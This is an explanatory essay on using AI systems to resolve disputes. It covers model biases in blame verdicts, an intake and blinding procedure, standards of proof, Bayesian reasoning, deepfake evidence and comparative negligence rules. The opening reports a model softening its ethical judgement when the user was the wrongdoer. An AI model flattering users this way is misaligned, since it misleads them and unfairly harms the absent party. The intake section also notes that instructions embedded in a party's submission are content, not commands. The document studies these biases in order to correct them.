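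In one example, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury towards a conviction. The AI called this "highly unethical" when the story was about a third person. Its reply was milder when the user was the juror, and when the user had also been feeling sad, it said that some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable. In a dispute, a person's distress can be good evidence of how much harm they suffered, but it is very weak evidence of who caused it.

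The parties' gender also affects verdicts. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 forum conflicts to include every combination of male and female parties. Changing one party's gender changed 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, depending on which of the four models was used. Some of those changes are noise, since the models also varied slightly on identical prompts. But noise should favour men and women about equally, and 64% to 73% of the changes favoured women.

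The other party's gender had a larger effect than the narrator's. Narrators had 9% to 52% lower odds of being blamed if they were women, but their odds were 2.7 to 9.2 times higher if the other party was a woman. These multiples somewhat exaggerate the practical effect, because the models cleared most narrators in every version. In one conflict, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the rent and the student debt. Three of the four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend and blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Across all comparisons, verdict changes that favoured women outnumbered the others by 1.7% to 5.2% of the total.

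Occupation and documents are harder to correct for because they interact. In Lee's dispute between the student and the professor, one has a medical report of a bruised face and the other has an undocumented broken foot. The full results show how much this interaction varies between models. The table counts the replies, out of 200 runs in each condition, that gave protective advice to only one party. Nearly all the others advised both.

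| Model | Student holds the report | Professor holds the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 for the student, 0 for the professor | 2 for the student, 95 for the professor |
| Qwen3-235B | 144 for the student, 1 for the professor | 2 for the student, 44 for the professor |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 130 for the student, 0 for the professor | 0 for the student, 3 for the professor |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 for the student, 2 for the professor | 10 for the student, 0 for the professor |
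| Grok 4.5 | 2 for the student, 0 for the professor | 0 for either |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 for either | 0 for either |

With Claude, the same report helped whichever party held it. With Qwen it also helped either party, but less evenly. With GPT-5.6 Terra it helped almost only the student, and with Llama the student came out ahead whoever had the report. A designer could not correct for this by giving documents a fixed extra weight, because the size of the effect depends on both the model and who holds the report.

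Job titles had a similar effect in a dispute Lee tested between a dog's owner and a cat's owner. Llama blamed the dog's owner in 128 of 200 runs, but in only 7 after Lee made the dog's owner a prosecutor and the cat's owner a police officer. Claude's and Grok's answers barely changed.

Lee's experiment cannot show whether the models were responding to the report or to a visible injury to the face, because in the dispute between the student and the professor, the report always came with the bruise and the missing document always with the broken foot. Her findings are also limited because she used invented stories in English with Western names, tested only a few occupations and classified every reply herself, although an automated check agreed with her classifications. The exact counts will not carry over to other disputes, but they are reason enough to check whether a system's answer depends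 on who holds a document.

### An intake procedure

Intake is the stage when the system collects both accounts, before anyone assesses them. A careful procedure can remove some of the cues that could favour one side and test for others.

1. Take separate statements. Ask both parties the same questions, and let neither read the other's answers until both have finished. Ask what happened in one part of the form and how it affected them in another, so that a mediator can use the account of their distress, and the party feels heard, without it colouring the question of who did what. The system should not comment on the merits at this stage or guess what the absent party would say. *ASIDE* (2026) cites 25 experiments in which people understood somebody better after getting that person's view directly, but not after trying to imagine it. Instructions found in a party's submission, such as a line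 telling the system to find for its author, are content to be assessed, never commands.

2. Use neutral labels. Put both accounts in the third person and replace names with random letters. Leave out gender and occupation unless they bear on a contested fact or on what somebody was required to do. The words "driver" and "cyclist" have to stay, because the two had different duties on the road. Check the result before using it, since GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the prompts it wrote for its own blinded copies in Christian and Mazor's experiment on decisions about people. Then give the edited accounts to a model that has seen nothing else.

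3. List the agreed and disputed points, and ask both parties to confirm the list. A point counts as agreed only if both have said so, and silence leaves it in dispute. The wording needs care. "The driver claims to have signalled, but the cyclist saw no signal" already favours the cyclist, because one party claims and the other sees. Cautious language is no guarantee of balance either. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), 63 of 72 model replies about ambiguous situations used words such as "maybe" while still building the answer around a single reading.

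4. Ask for missing evidence. Send both parties the same request with the same deadline, and say which disputed point the evidence would help to settle. If somebody reports a broken foot but has sent no document, ask for one before holding its absence against them. Note beside each document what it can prove. A medical report of a bruised face is good evidence of the bruise, but it seldom shows who struck first.

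5. Assess the case, then run it again with the labels and the order swapped. Everything else in the prompt should stay the same, because small changes in how a designer asks can alter the answer. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of the verdicts changed.

For the cyclist's case, the confirmed list would be short.

| Point | Cyclist | Driver | Status |
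|---|---|---|---|
| The car turned across the cyclist's path at dusk | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| The bicycle had no light | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| The cyclist's loss is $10,000 | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| The driver signalled before turning | No | Yes | Disputed |

The list is useful even if the system never decides anything, because it shows both parties which fact they disagree on and so which evidence is worth looking for.

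### If the verdict changes

The cyclist's case needs four versions, because her account can come first or second and either letter can stand for her. Each version needs several runs, because a model can give different verdicts on identical input. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, GPT-4.1's verdicts differed across three identical runs for 3.9% of posts, and DeepSeek V3's differed for 13.4%. Five runs of each version would give a rough idea of the normal variation. The designer should fix the number of runs in advance so that nobody can keep rerunning a case until they get the answer they want.

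If the system estimates the probability that the driver did not signal at about 60% in all four versions, the labels and the order make no visible difference, and the system can use that figure. But suppose the estimate averages 70% when the cyclist's account comes first and 50% when the driver's does. The weighted settlement is $2,000 plus $5,000 times the probability, so it would be $5,500 with the cyclist's account first and $4,500 with the driver's first, a $1,000 difference due to the order alone.

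When the answer depends on the labels or the order, someone should look for a fixable cause, such as a slanted item in the list of disputed points or one account that is much longer than the other. After the correction, the system can run all the versions again. If the answer still changes, the system should not make a binding finding on that point. A human should decide it from the statements and the evidence, knowing that the system's answer was unstable but without seeing a draft that favours either side.

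A mediator or a system that only recommends is freer to average the estimates from the different versions and tell the parties the range. Averaging largely cancels an advantage that always goes to the first account. In this example the average is 60%, so the recommendation would still be $5,000, with a note that the system's estimates ran from $4,500 to $5,500.

If the answer varies as much between identical runs as between swapped ones, there is no sign of favouritism. But the evidence is probably too thin to support a confident finding, and the next step is to ask for more.

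A verdict that stays the same when the letters are swapped can still be wrong, because the swap doesn't remove bias that comes from the content, such as a preference for the better writer or for the party with a document. Only tests on cases with known answers can measure accuracy. A designer can look for some of these content biases by swapping other details, for instance by changing both parties' genders or giving the medical report to the other person. These altered versions describe events that did not happen, so the designer should use them only to detect bias and not average them into the result.

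### Relevant facts that blinding can hide

The most serious objection to blinding is that it removes some information that matters. A professor may control a student's grades, and a manager may decide an employee's shifts. If an employee signed a statement accepting the blame for a broken machine, the other party's power to dismiss her is a good reason to doubt the statement. A system given only the labels Person D and Person Q would treat it as a voluntary admission.

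Lee accepts that occupations can be properly relevant to a decision, and Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact instead of being blind to it. In a complaint of sex discrimination, the parties' gender is part of the claim, so the claim can't be decided without it.

Much of the conflict disappears if the system replaces a title with the specific power that matters. "Person D could end Person Q's employment" gives the assessor what it needs to judge the signed statement, without the prestige of the title "director". Each party should be able to ask for such a fact to be restored by saying which disputed point it affects, and the other party should be able to reply. The employee would probably raise the threat of dismissal herself, but some people who depend on the other party may be afraid to. The intake form should therefore ask both sides whether either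 had power over the other's job, home, money or immigration status.

The system can then assess the case twice, in separate conversations, once without the fact and once with it. If the finding changes, the explanation should connect the fact to a particular piece of evidence. For example, the explanation might be that the signed admission carries less weight because Person D could dismiss Person Q. The manager can contest that reason, perhaps by showing that the employee wrote the statement after she had left the company. If the finding changes without such a connection, the added fact has probably acted as a status cue, and a human should decide the point.

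This still requires somebody to judge which facts are relevant, and a bare description of power may sway a model in some of the ways a job title does. But that choice of facts is visible, whereas nobody can tell from an answer whether the model followed an instruction to ignore status.

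## Deciding what happened when the accounts conflict

Once both parties have confirmed which points they dispute, somebody has to decide them. If no camera footage turns up in the cyclist's case, nobody can find out for certain whether the driver signalled. The law has long had rules for deciding facts that remain uncertain.

### Who must prove a fact, and how well

The burden of proof determines which party loses on a point if the evidence does not settle it. In civil cases it normally falls on the party who needs the fact to win something, so the cyclist has to prove that the driver did not signal. If the decision-maker finds both accounts equally likely, the cyclist loses that point and receives $2,000.

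*Second-Order Proof Rules* (Pardo, 2009) describes three American standards of proof. "Preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil cases, means more likely than not, or a probability above 50%. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" applies in criminal cases. "Clear and convincing evidence" lies between them, and American courts apply it to some serious accusations in civil cases, such as fraud in many states. Judges seldom attach numbers to the two stricter standards, but *A Broad Research Based Perspective on the Standard of Evidence* (2019), a presentation on campus misconduct cases, puts "clear and convincing" at roughly 67 to 80% and "beyond a reasonable doubt" above 95%. English civil courts use "more likely than not" even for serious accusations.

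*Apples and Oranges* (Kaye, 1987) explains these thresholds as a way of minimising the harm from mistakes. Let p be the probability that the claimant's version is true, R the harm of wrongly making a respondent pay, and C the harm of wrongly refusing a claimant. Deciding for the claimant does an average harm of (1 − p) × R, and deciding for the respondent does an average harm of p × C, so deciding for the claimant is less harmful when p is greater than R ÷ (R + C). When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly finding that somebody committed fraud is four times as bad as leaving a fraud without a remedy, the threshold rises to 80%.

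A California appeal court reached much the same view in *Masellis v Law Office of Leslie F. Jensen* (2020), which the legal research service Alexi excerpts. The court said that the parties share the risk of error "more or less equally" under the ordinary standard of proof, and that any other standard favors one side's interests.

A probability of 60% can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. The legal scholar Neil Cohen proposed that the claimant should win only if the whole margin of error around the estimate lies above 50%, so an estimate based on little evidence would have to be higher. Kaye replied that this confuses two kinds of probability and produces more mistakes. In his example, a batch of computer chips came from one of two machines. Half the chips from the poor machine work, compared with 60% from the better one, and the poor machine makes twice as many batches. Somebody tests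 100 chips and has to say which machine made them. Choosing whichever machine is more probable given the test is wrong 14% of the time. Requiring 95% confidence before naming the better machine is wrong 15% of the time, and the version Cohen favoured is wrong 16% of the time.

These differences are small, and Kaye's argument assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But the argument suggests that a designer should respond to thin evidence by looking for more, and leave the threshold unchanged once the search is over.

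### How one statement turns even odds into 60%

The 60% in the cyclist's case could come from a single witness. The odds would start even, because the parties contradict each other and no evidence yet favours either. A pedestrian might then report that the car's indicator was off. From where she stood, in that light, people would say this in 60% of cases in which the driver had not signalled and in 40% of cases in which the driver had. Her statement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the driver did not signal as if the driver did. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

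Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1), or 60%.

The starting odds and the ratio are both judgements. Even odds are a natural choice for a neutral decision-maker, but they are still a choice, and somebody has to estimate how often a pedestrian would miss an indicator at dusk. If the system states both figures, the driver can challenge either one, for instance by showing that a parked van blocked the pedestrian's view.

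The most common way to misuse the theorem is to count the same evidence twice. If the pedestrian spoke to a police officer that evening and emailed the platform a week later, multiplying by 1.5 for each statement gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. But she would probably have written the same email whether or not her first account was right, so the email's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 60%. A figure of 69% would be right if the second statement came from another pedestrian who had watched from across the road and never spoken to the first. If the two had talked about the crash before giving their statements, the right figure would be between 60% and 69%.

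Forensic laboratories have the same problem when a second examiner checks a match. Kaye's *FA Error Rate and PCAST Report* uses a false-match rate of 1.52%. If two examiners' errors are independent, the chance that both make that mistake falls to 0.0231%. Their errors might be independent if the second examiner does not know the first's answer. If they are not independent, the second opinion adds less assurance.

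AI systems create more opportunities for this error. A machine-written summary of the pedestrian's statement, a timeline that includes it and a second run of the same model all repeat one observation, so none of them should change the odds.

### How large the mistakes are, and who bears them

At 60%, an adjudicator applying the ordinary standard would find that the driver did not signal and award $7,000. The adjudicator could instead order the driver to pay the weighted average, $5,000. Either award may be wrong, and the table shows by how much.

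| | Find "no signal", award $7,000 | Weight by probability, award $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error if the driver did not signal (60%) | None | $2,000 too little |
| Error if the driver signalled (40%) | $5,000 too much | $3,000 too much |
| Expected absolute error | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Expected squared error | 10 million | 6 million |

The expected absolute error is the average size of the mistake, which is 0.4 × $5,000 for the finding and 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $3,000 for the weighted award. Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones extra weight, so one $5,000 error counts as much as twenty-five $1,000 errors.

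The ranking does not depend on these particular numbers. Let D be the gap between the two awards and p the probability of the likelier version. A finding for the likelier version has an expected error of (1 − p)D, and the weighted award has 2p(1 − p)D, which is larger whenever p is above 50% and below 100%. The expected squared error is (1 − p)D² for the finding and p(1 − p)D² for the weighted award, which is smaller whenever p is below 100%.

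The original papers disagree on this point. *Expected Value Arbitration* (Davis, 2004) credits Kaye with the general result that deciding for one side gives a smaller average error than weighting. *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard* (Kaye, 1982) concluded that the usual standard is right in most cases with a single possible defendant, but noted an important exception. Davis also reports the opposing argument from *Framework for Evaluating the Preponderance-Of-The-Evidence Standard* (Orloff and Stedinger, 1983) that one large error can matter more than many small ones with the same total.

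In a hundred disputes identical to the cyclist's, a decision-maker who always found "no signal" would make the forty drivers who did signal overpay by $5,000 each. That is $200,000 of error, all borne by drivers. Always awarding $5,000 would give sixty cyclists $2,000 too little each and make forty drivers overpay by $3,000 each. The total error would rise to $240,000, but it would be split equally between cyclists and drivers, and no award would be off by more than $3,000.

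Which is better depends partly on how a loss affects whoever bears it. An uninsured driver might borrow money to pay a mistaken $5,000 award, while an insurer with thousands of claims would hardly notice it and should prefer the smaller total.

### Arguments over awards weighted by probability

Weighting the award by probability removes the sudden jump in the award at 50%. Nobody can measure the probability of a missed signal finely enough to tell 49% from 51%. Under the ordinary standard, that difference shifts $5,000 from one person to the other, while a weighted award would change by $100.

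Weighting also deals better with some repeated wrongs. Suppose a factory's fumes caused 40% of the lung disease in a town, and nobody can tell which patients would have been ill anyway. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the factory pays nothing, because each patient's claim is only 40% likely to be true. If the figure were 60%, the factory would pay for every patient. Davis notes that Saul Levmore, another legal scholar, showed that weighting doesn't necessarily produce the larger average error in such cases.

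The main worry about weighting is that it may make people less careful before an accident. De Mot and Miceli (2014), in *Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages*, simulated trials in which each side chooses how much to spend on evidence. Careful defendants paid more on average under weighted awards than under the ordinary standard, and careless ones paid less, which weakens the reward for taking care. They also cite an earlier model by Leshem and Miller in which the ordinary standard generally led more people to comply with the law but could also increase litigation. *Preponderance of Evidence* similarly derives the result that the ordinary standard, with the usual limits on admissible evidence, gives people the greatest incentive to be careful.

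All of this comes from theoretical models, not real courts. In De Mot and Miceli's simulations, weighting also has one clear advantage. Less depends on winning, so the two sides spend less on fighting when evidence costs them both the same, unless the case is very weak or very strong.

In *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, Pelled (2021) argues that the choice between weighting and the ordinary standard depends on who knows the truth. If neither the parties nor the court can know it, weighting is better. If the parties know it but cannot prove it to the court, the ordinary standard is better. If only one party knows it, weighting is sometimes better. The driver presumably knows whether the indicator was on, and so does the cyclist if she was watching the car, so on Pelled's view that question is a poor candidate for weighting. Whether a bicycle light would have prevented the crash is a better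 candidate, because neither of them can know.

Some proposals mix the two. Abramowicz (2001), in *A Compromise Approach to Compromise Verdicts*, would, as Davis describes it, let the decision-maker choose between a full result and a partial one according to how probable the claim is. Davis prefers to leave courts as they are and let parties choose a compromise in arbitration. His arbitrator would weight the award by the probability that the claimant would win at trial, which can differ a good deal from the probability that she is right. In his example, one driver is 70% likely to have run a red light, but the other has a 90% chance of persuading a jury of it and winning $100,000. Davis would award $90,000, which has an expected error of $34,000, the same as a trial. An award of $70,000 would have an expected error of $42,000.

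If 85% of courts would find for the cyclist on the evidence she has, Davis's method gives $6,250 instead of $5,000. A system that recommends a settlement should therefore tell the parties whether its percentage is a forecast of how courts would rule, because a cyclist needs that forecast to decide whether to go to court.

The ordinary standard is the safer default for a binding decision because the parties would expect it and it keeps the average error down. Weighting suits recommendations, which either party can refuse, and arbitrations in which both have agreed to it. Davis thinks such an agreement would particularly help people who cannot risk losing everything, but he concedes that a powerful opponent may refuse it because the threat of a trial is useful.

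### Two doubtful facts at once

Many claims depend on more than one contested fact. Suppose a customer sues a bicycle repair shop after a fall and has to prove both that the shop agreed to check her brakes and that the brakes failed. The evidence on each point is separate, and each is 60% probable. Each passes the ordinary standard of proof, so a decision-maker who considers them one at a time will find for her. But the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so she wins even though she probably should have lost. Scholars of evidence call this the conjunction paradox.

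Requiring the whole claim to exceed 50% would remove the paradox, but it would also make claims with many elements very hard to win, however the law divided them up. With two independent facts, the customer would have to prove each to about 71%, and with five, to about 87%.

In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013), Edward Cheng argues that the standard of proof is a comparison between the probabilities of rival stories, not a fixed 50% line. The customer's story, that the shop agreed to check the brakes and they failed, has a probability of 36%. The shop could say that it agreed to check the brakes and they held (24%), that they failed but it never agreed to check them (24%), or that neither happened (16%). The customer's story is more probable than each of these. Cheng's account seems a fair description of how people argue about evidence, but it depends on making the shop commit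 to one story. If the shop may reply only that some part of the claim is untrue, that reply has a 64% probability of being true.

*Death of Paradox* uses non-classical logic, which gives up some assumptions of ordinary probability. In one such logic, a claim with several parts is as strong as its weakest part, so two facts each established to 60% are jointly established to 60%. This rule works well for matters of degree, such as how careless a repair was. It is harder to accept for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the brakes failed. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* also denies that there is a paradox, but concedes that earlier formal proofs of this "convinced virtually no one in the legal academy".

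A more modest reply is that contested facts are seldom independent. If both points rest on the customer's word, whatever makes her believable on one makes her believable on the other, and the probability that both are true may be close to 60%. This makes the paradox much milder but doesn't remove it. A system can at least report the probability of the whole claim beside the probability of each fact. If each fact meets the standard of proof but the whole claim does not, the system should say so in its reasons, and a settlement may be wiser than a ruling.

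### When the only evidence is a statistic

In an example that the legal scholar Laurence Tribe made famous, a bus hits a woman and she sues the Blue Bus Company. Her only evidence is that the company operates 80% of the buses in town. Judged by probability alone, she should win easily, but most people feel she should lose.

Kaye's explanation is that the claimant has left out evidence. Timetables or a driver's log would be easy for her to get, and when a claimant doesn't produce evidence that is easy to get, the decision-maker may suspect that it would not have helped. Once the decision-maker takes that into account, the probability is no longer 80%. Kaye thinks it is not at all clear that she should lose if she had searched properly and found nothing.

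Others object to the statistic itself. The company's share of the buses would be 80% whichever bus had hit her, whereas a witness who reports a blue bus is normally responding to the bus that was there. Another objection is that if market share decided every such case, the Blue Bus Company would pay for its competitors' accidents as well as its own, and the competitors would have less reason to drive carefully.

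Language models have learned many generalisations of this kind and may use them unasked. Suppose a survey found that 70% of drivers signal at the junction where the cyclist was hit. If the system starts from those odds instead of even ones, the pedestrian's statement raises the probability that the driver didn't signal to only 39%, and the cyclist loses the point because of what other drivers do. The survey figure is also the wrong one to use because it covers all turns, and drivers probably fail to signal more often in turns that end in a crash. A system should first ask for evidence about this driver and this turn, and should use such a statistic only after showing it to both parties and letting them reply.

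### If the evidence stays balanced

Suppose the pedestrian withdraws her statement, and the odds return to even. The simplest course is to apply the burden of proof, so the cyclist receives $2,000. This approach is predictable and gives claimants a reason to gather evidence early, but in half of such cases the cyclist deserved $5,000 more.

The decision-maker can also rule only on the facts both sides accept. The driver owes at least $2,000 on either account, so the driver can pay that now while the parties keep negotiating over the other $5,000. The immediate payment is the same as under the burden of proof, but the disputed part stays open. In 1964, John Coons proposed that a judge who is evenly torn should split the difference, which would give the cyclist $4,500.

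A third option is to obtain one more piece of evidence, if it is worth the cost. At even odds, any finding about the signal has an expected error of $2,500, so footage that was sure to settle the point would be worth up to $2,500. A one-in-ten chance of finding such footage would be worth $250, which easily justifies an email to the nearest shop asking for it. A $1,500 crash reconstruction may well have no chance of showing whether the driver signalled, and it would need at least a 60% chance to be worth buying.

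Weaker evidence is worth less than people expect. When the odds are even, a witness as reliable as the pedestrian reduces the expected error from $2,500 to $2,000, a benefit of $500. If the probability is already 60%, another such witness doesn't reduce the expected error at all. Agreement would raise the probability to 69% without changing the finding, and disagreement would lower it to 50%, where either finding is equally likely to be wrong. This arithmetic ignores other benefits, such as the losing party feeling that they had a proper hearing, but it is a useful check on a system that keeps asking for more evidence.

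The cost of obtaining missing evidence matters less when one party already has it. If a driver has a dashboard camera but won't produce the recording, the decision-maker has some reason to think the recording would help the cyclist. Kaye draws a similar inference in his reply to the Blue Bus case.

Finally, the system can refer the case to a person with the power to question the parties or order the release of records. A person who only rereads the same two statements is unlikely to learn more from them.

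### Fabricated images and documents

All these calculations assume that photographs and invoices are genuine. Generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to make, although courts have encountered few so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake (an AI-generated recording or image that passes for a real one).

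The true number of fakes may be higher, since nobody counts the ones that succeed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught it, and nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings. Court cases may also be a poor guide to online refund claims, where the only evidence is often one uploaded photograph.

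Fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance for judges calls this the "liar's dividend", according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* by the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026). The guidance advises judges to look at the rest of the evidence when someone claims an item is fake, rather than accept the claim just because the technology exists or dismiss it out of hand.

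The Iowa Supreme Court took a similar approach in *State v Amyda*, which *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes. A woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. The police could not find the device that recorded it or trace the file's history. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough to admit the video. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video.

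Labelling a synthetic video as synthetic does not make it reliable. In September 2026 an Arizona appeal court set aside a manslaughter sentence because the judge had relied on an AI recreation of the victim speaking words of forgiveness that his sister had imagined. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that everyone knew the video was artificial, but it still presented the sister's words as his. If the cyclist submits an AI-generated reconstruction in which the indicator stays off, the system should give it no weight of its own, because it adds nothing to her statement.

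Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers an item in an American federal court currently needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* contrasts this with the higher standard in a draft Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) sets out the draft, under which the challenger would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is a deepfake. The party who offered it would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

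The draft is not in force. The committee had prepared but not approved it by May 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) deferred it for further study. The report also recommended no action for now on the proposed Rule 707. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* says that rule would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability test that courts already use for experts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are getting closer to shelving the whole project.

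Arbitrators and platforms can usually set their own rules of evidence, and the draft's two steps are a sensible model for them. Suppose the driver submits a clip from a following car that shows the indicator flashing. If the cyclist says only that AI could have made it, the clip should still count as evidence. If she points out that the road in the clip is dry even though it rained all afternoon, the driver should have to show that the clip is probably genuine.

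A person without a lawyer may not know what to look for, so the system should make simple checks in every case, even if no one objects. It can ask for the original file instead of a screenshot, and ask who recorded it and who has held it since. It can compare the clip with the weather, the layout of the junction and the time of the emergency call. For a document, the best check is usually to confirm it with the clinic or garage that supposedly issued it, using contact details that did not come from the document.

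A flag from detection software is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 photographs submitted to a platform are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine photographs, so only 27% of the flagged photographs are fake. Kaye applied the same calculation to lie detectors, where the reliability of a result also depends heavily on how many of the people tested are lying. A flag is a good reason to ask for the original file, but on these numbers it falls well short of showing that somebody faked the photograph, and even further short of the stricter standard an accusation of fraud deserves.

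## Dividing fault between the parties

The cyclist's award depends on state law as well as the division of fault. If an adjudicator finds that the driver did not signal and assigns the driver 70% of the fault, the cyclist would get $7,000 of her $10,000 loss in California. She would get nothing in Alabama, where the law bars recovery by a plaintiff who is partly to blame.

### The American rules

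Alabama still applies contributory negligence, which bars recovery by a claimant who is even 1% at fault. American courts took the rule from English common law in the nineteenth century and softened it with exceptions, such as when the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident. Juries softened it further by disregarding it. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, cite a New York judge who remarked in 1970 that a jury would probably have ignored the contributory negligence instruction and compared the parties' fault.

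The number of states with some form of comparative negligence rose from seven in 1969 to more than 25 in 1974, and to 46 by the mid-1990s. Maryland kept the old rule, under which a plaintiff who was also negligent recovers nothing. When its highest court agreed to hear *Coleman v Soccer Association of Columbia*, Lande and MacAlister (2012), in *Comparative Negligence with Joint & Several Liability*, thought the rule might finally disappear there. Coleman, a volunteer coach, had grabbed the crossbar of a soccer goal, which fell on him. The jury found both him and the association negligent, so he got nothing. In 2013 the court kept the rule and left any change to the legislature.

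Pure comparative negligence reduces the award by the claimant's share of fault, so even a claimant who is 99% at fault can recover 1% of the loss. California adopted this rule in *Li v Yellow Cab* (1975), in which a speeding taxi hit a driver who had turned across oncoming lanes.

Modified comparative negligence works in the same way up to a threshold of claimant fault, beyond which the claimant recovers nothing. Some states bar recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50%. Tennessee's highest court adopted this rule in *McIntyre v Balentine* (1992), after a collision between two men who had both been drinking. Other states bar recovery only when the claimant's share is above 50%. The Iowa Legislature's *Comparative fault* statute, for example, denies recovery only to a claimant whose share exceeds the defendants' combined share.

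*Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, lists each state's rule. The table also shows what the cyclist would receive under each version of the facts.

| Rule | Where it applies | Driver did not signal (cyclist 30% at fault) | Driver signalled (cyclist 80% at fault) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 4 states and the District of Columbia | $0 | $0 |
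| Pure comparative negligence | 10 states | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| Modified, bar at 50% | 10 states | $7,000 | $0 |
| Modified, bar above 50% | 25 states | $7,000 | $0 |

The remaining state, South Dakota, bars any claimant whose negligence was more than slight. Some jurisdictions also make exceptions for certain claims. Since 2016 the District of Columbia has barred cyclists and pedestrians hit by motor vehicles only if they bear more than half the fault. Indiana applies contributory negligence to claims against public bodies, so a cyclist who would get $7,000 after colliding with a private car may get nothing after colliding with a city bus.

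Courts have usually chosen the pure form and legislatures a modified one. Ten of the eleven states that switched through their courts between 1969 and 1984 chose the pure form, while 22 of the 26 that switched through their legislatures chose a modified one. Insurers lobbied for the modified form, but almost all scholars preferred the pure form, according to Arthur Best's *Impediments to Reasonable Tort Reform* (2007). Recent changes have nevertheless moved away from the pure form. Florida adopted a bar above 50% in 2023, and Louisiana did so for accidents from January 2026. New York, which had used the pure form since 1975, made an exception for car injury claims in May 2026, apparently to bring down insurance premiums, according to the New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026).

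Supporters of a bar argue that at some point people are responsible for their own harm. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom argues that any strict threshold is arbitrary, because a claimant at 50.1% gets nothing while one at 49.9% may get a substantial sum. Engstrom's argument seems stronger, because the pure rule already gives a claimant less as her share of the fault rises, and the supporters' argument does not explain why the last percentage point should cost her half the loss. A bar also treats the two sides differently, since a claimant who is 40% to blame bears 40% of her own loss, but a respondent who is 40% to blame for somebody else's loss pays none of it.

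### France, where the signal would hardly matter

French law treats road accidents differently. Under a 1985 statute known as the *loi Badinter*, a pedestrian or cyclist injured by a motor vehicle receives full compensation, normally from the driver's insurer. The victim's own fault counts only if it was inexcusable and was the sole cause of the accident, and the courts treat fault as inexcusable only when it involves deliberate and exceptionally serious recklessness. Victims under 16 or over 70 have even stronger protection. The victim's fault can still reduce compensation for property damage.

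If the cyclist's $10,000 loss were all for injuries, she would almost certainly receive the full amount in France whether or not the driver signalled, so nobody would need to look for camera footage. The drawback is that drivers collectively pay, through their insurance premiums, for some harm that careless cyclists cause themselves. A system that handles disputes in several countries therefore has to identify the applicable rule before it asks the parties for evidence, because a factual disagreement that decides the case in Iowa may be irrelevant in France.

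### How an adjudicator reaches a percentage

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential restatements of American law. In *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, Edelman (2007) quotes Section 8 of the apportionment volume of the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which lists two factors for dividing fault. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to do harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. Iowa's statute requires the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, to consider much the same two factors.

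The strength of a causal connection is a vague idea. The accompanying comments suggest considering how remote the conduct was from the harm, when each person acted, and whether the harm was of the kind that the conduct risked. They also warn against treating the percentages as shares of causation. If the crash required both the missing light and the driver's carelessness, then each was necessary for the whole injury, and neither caused 30% of it.

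The two factors give reasons for the shares assumed so far in the cyclist's case. A driver who did not signal skipped two precautions, signalling and looking properly, and a signal would probably have given the cyclist time to brake. That supports a large share for the driver. If the driver did signal, the cyclist had a warning and rode on without a light, so most of the fault is hers. Other facts could change the shares in either version. If street lamps lit the junction brightly, the missing bicycle light made less difference and her share should fall. If the driver was reading a message, the driver's share should rise.

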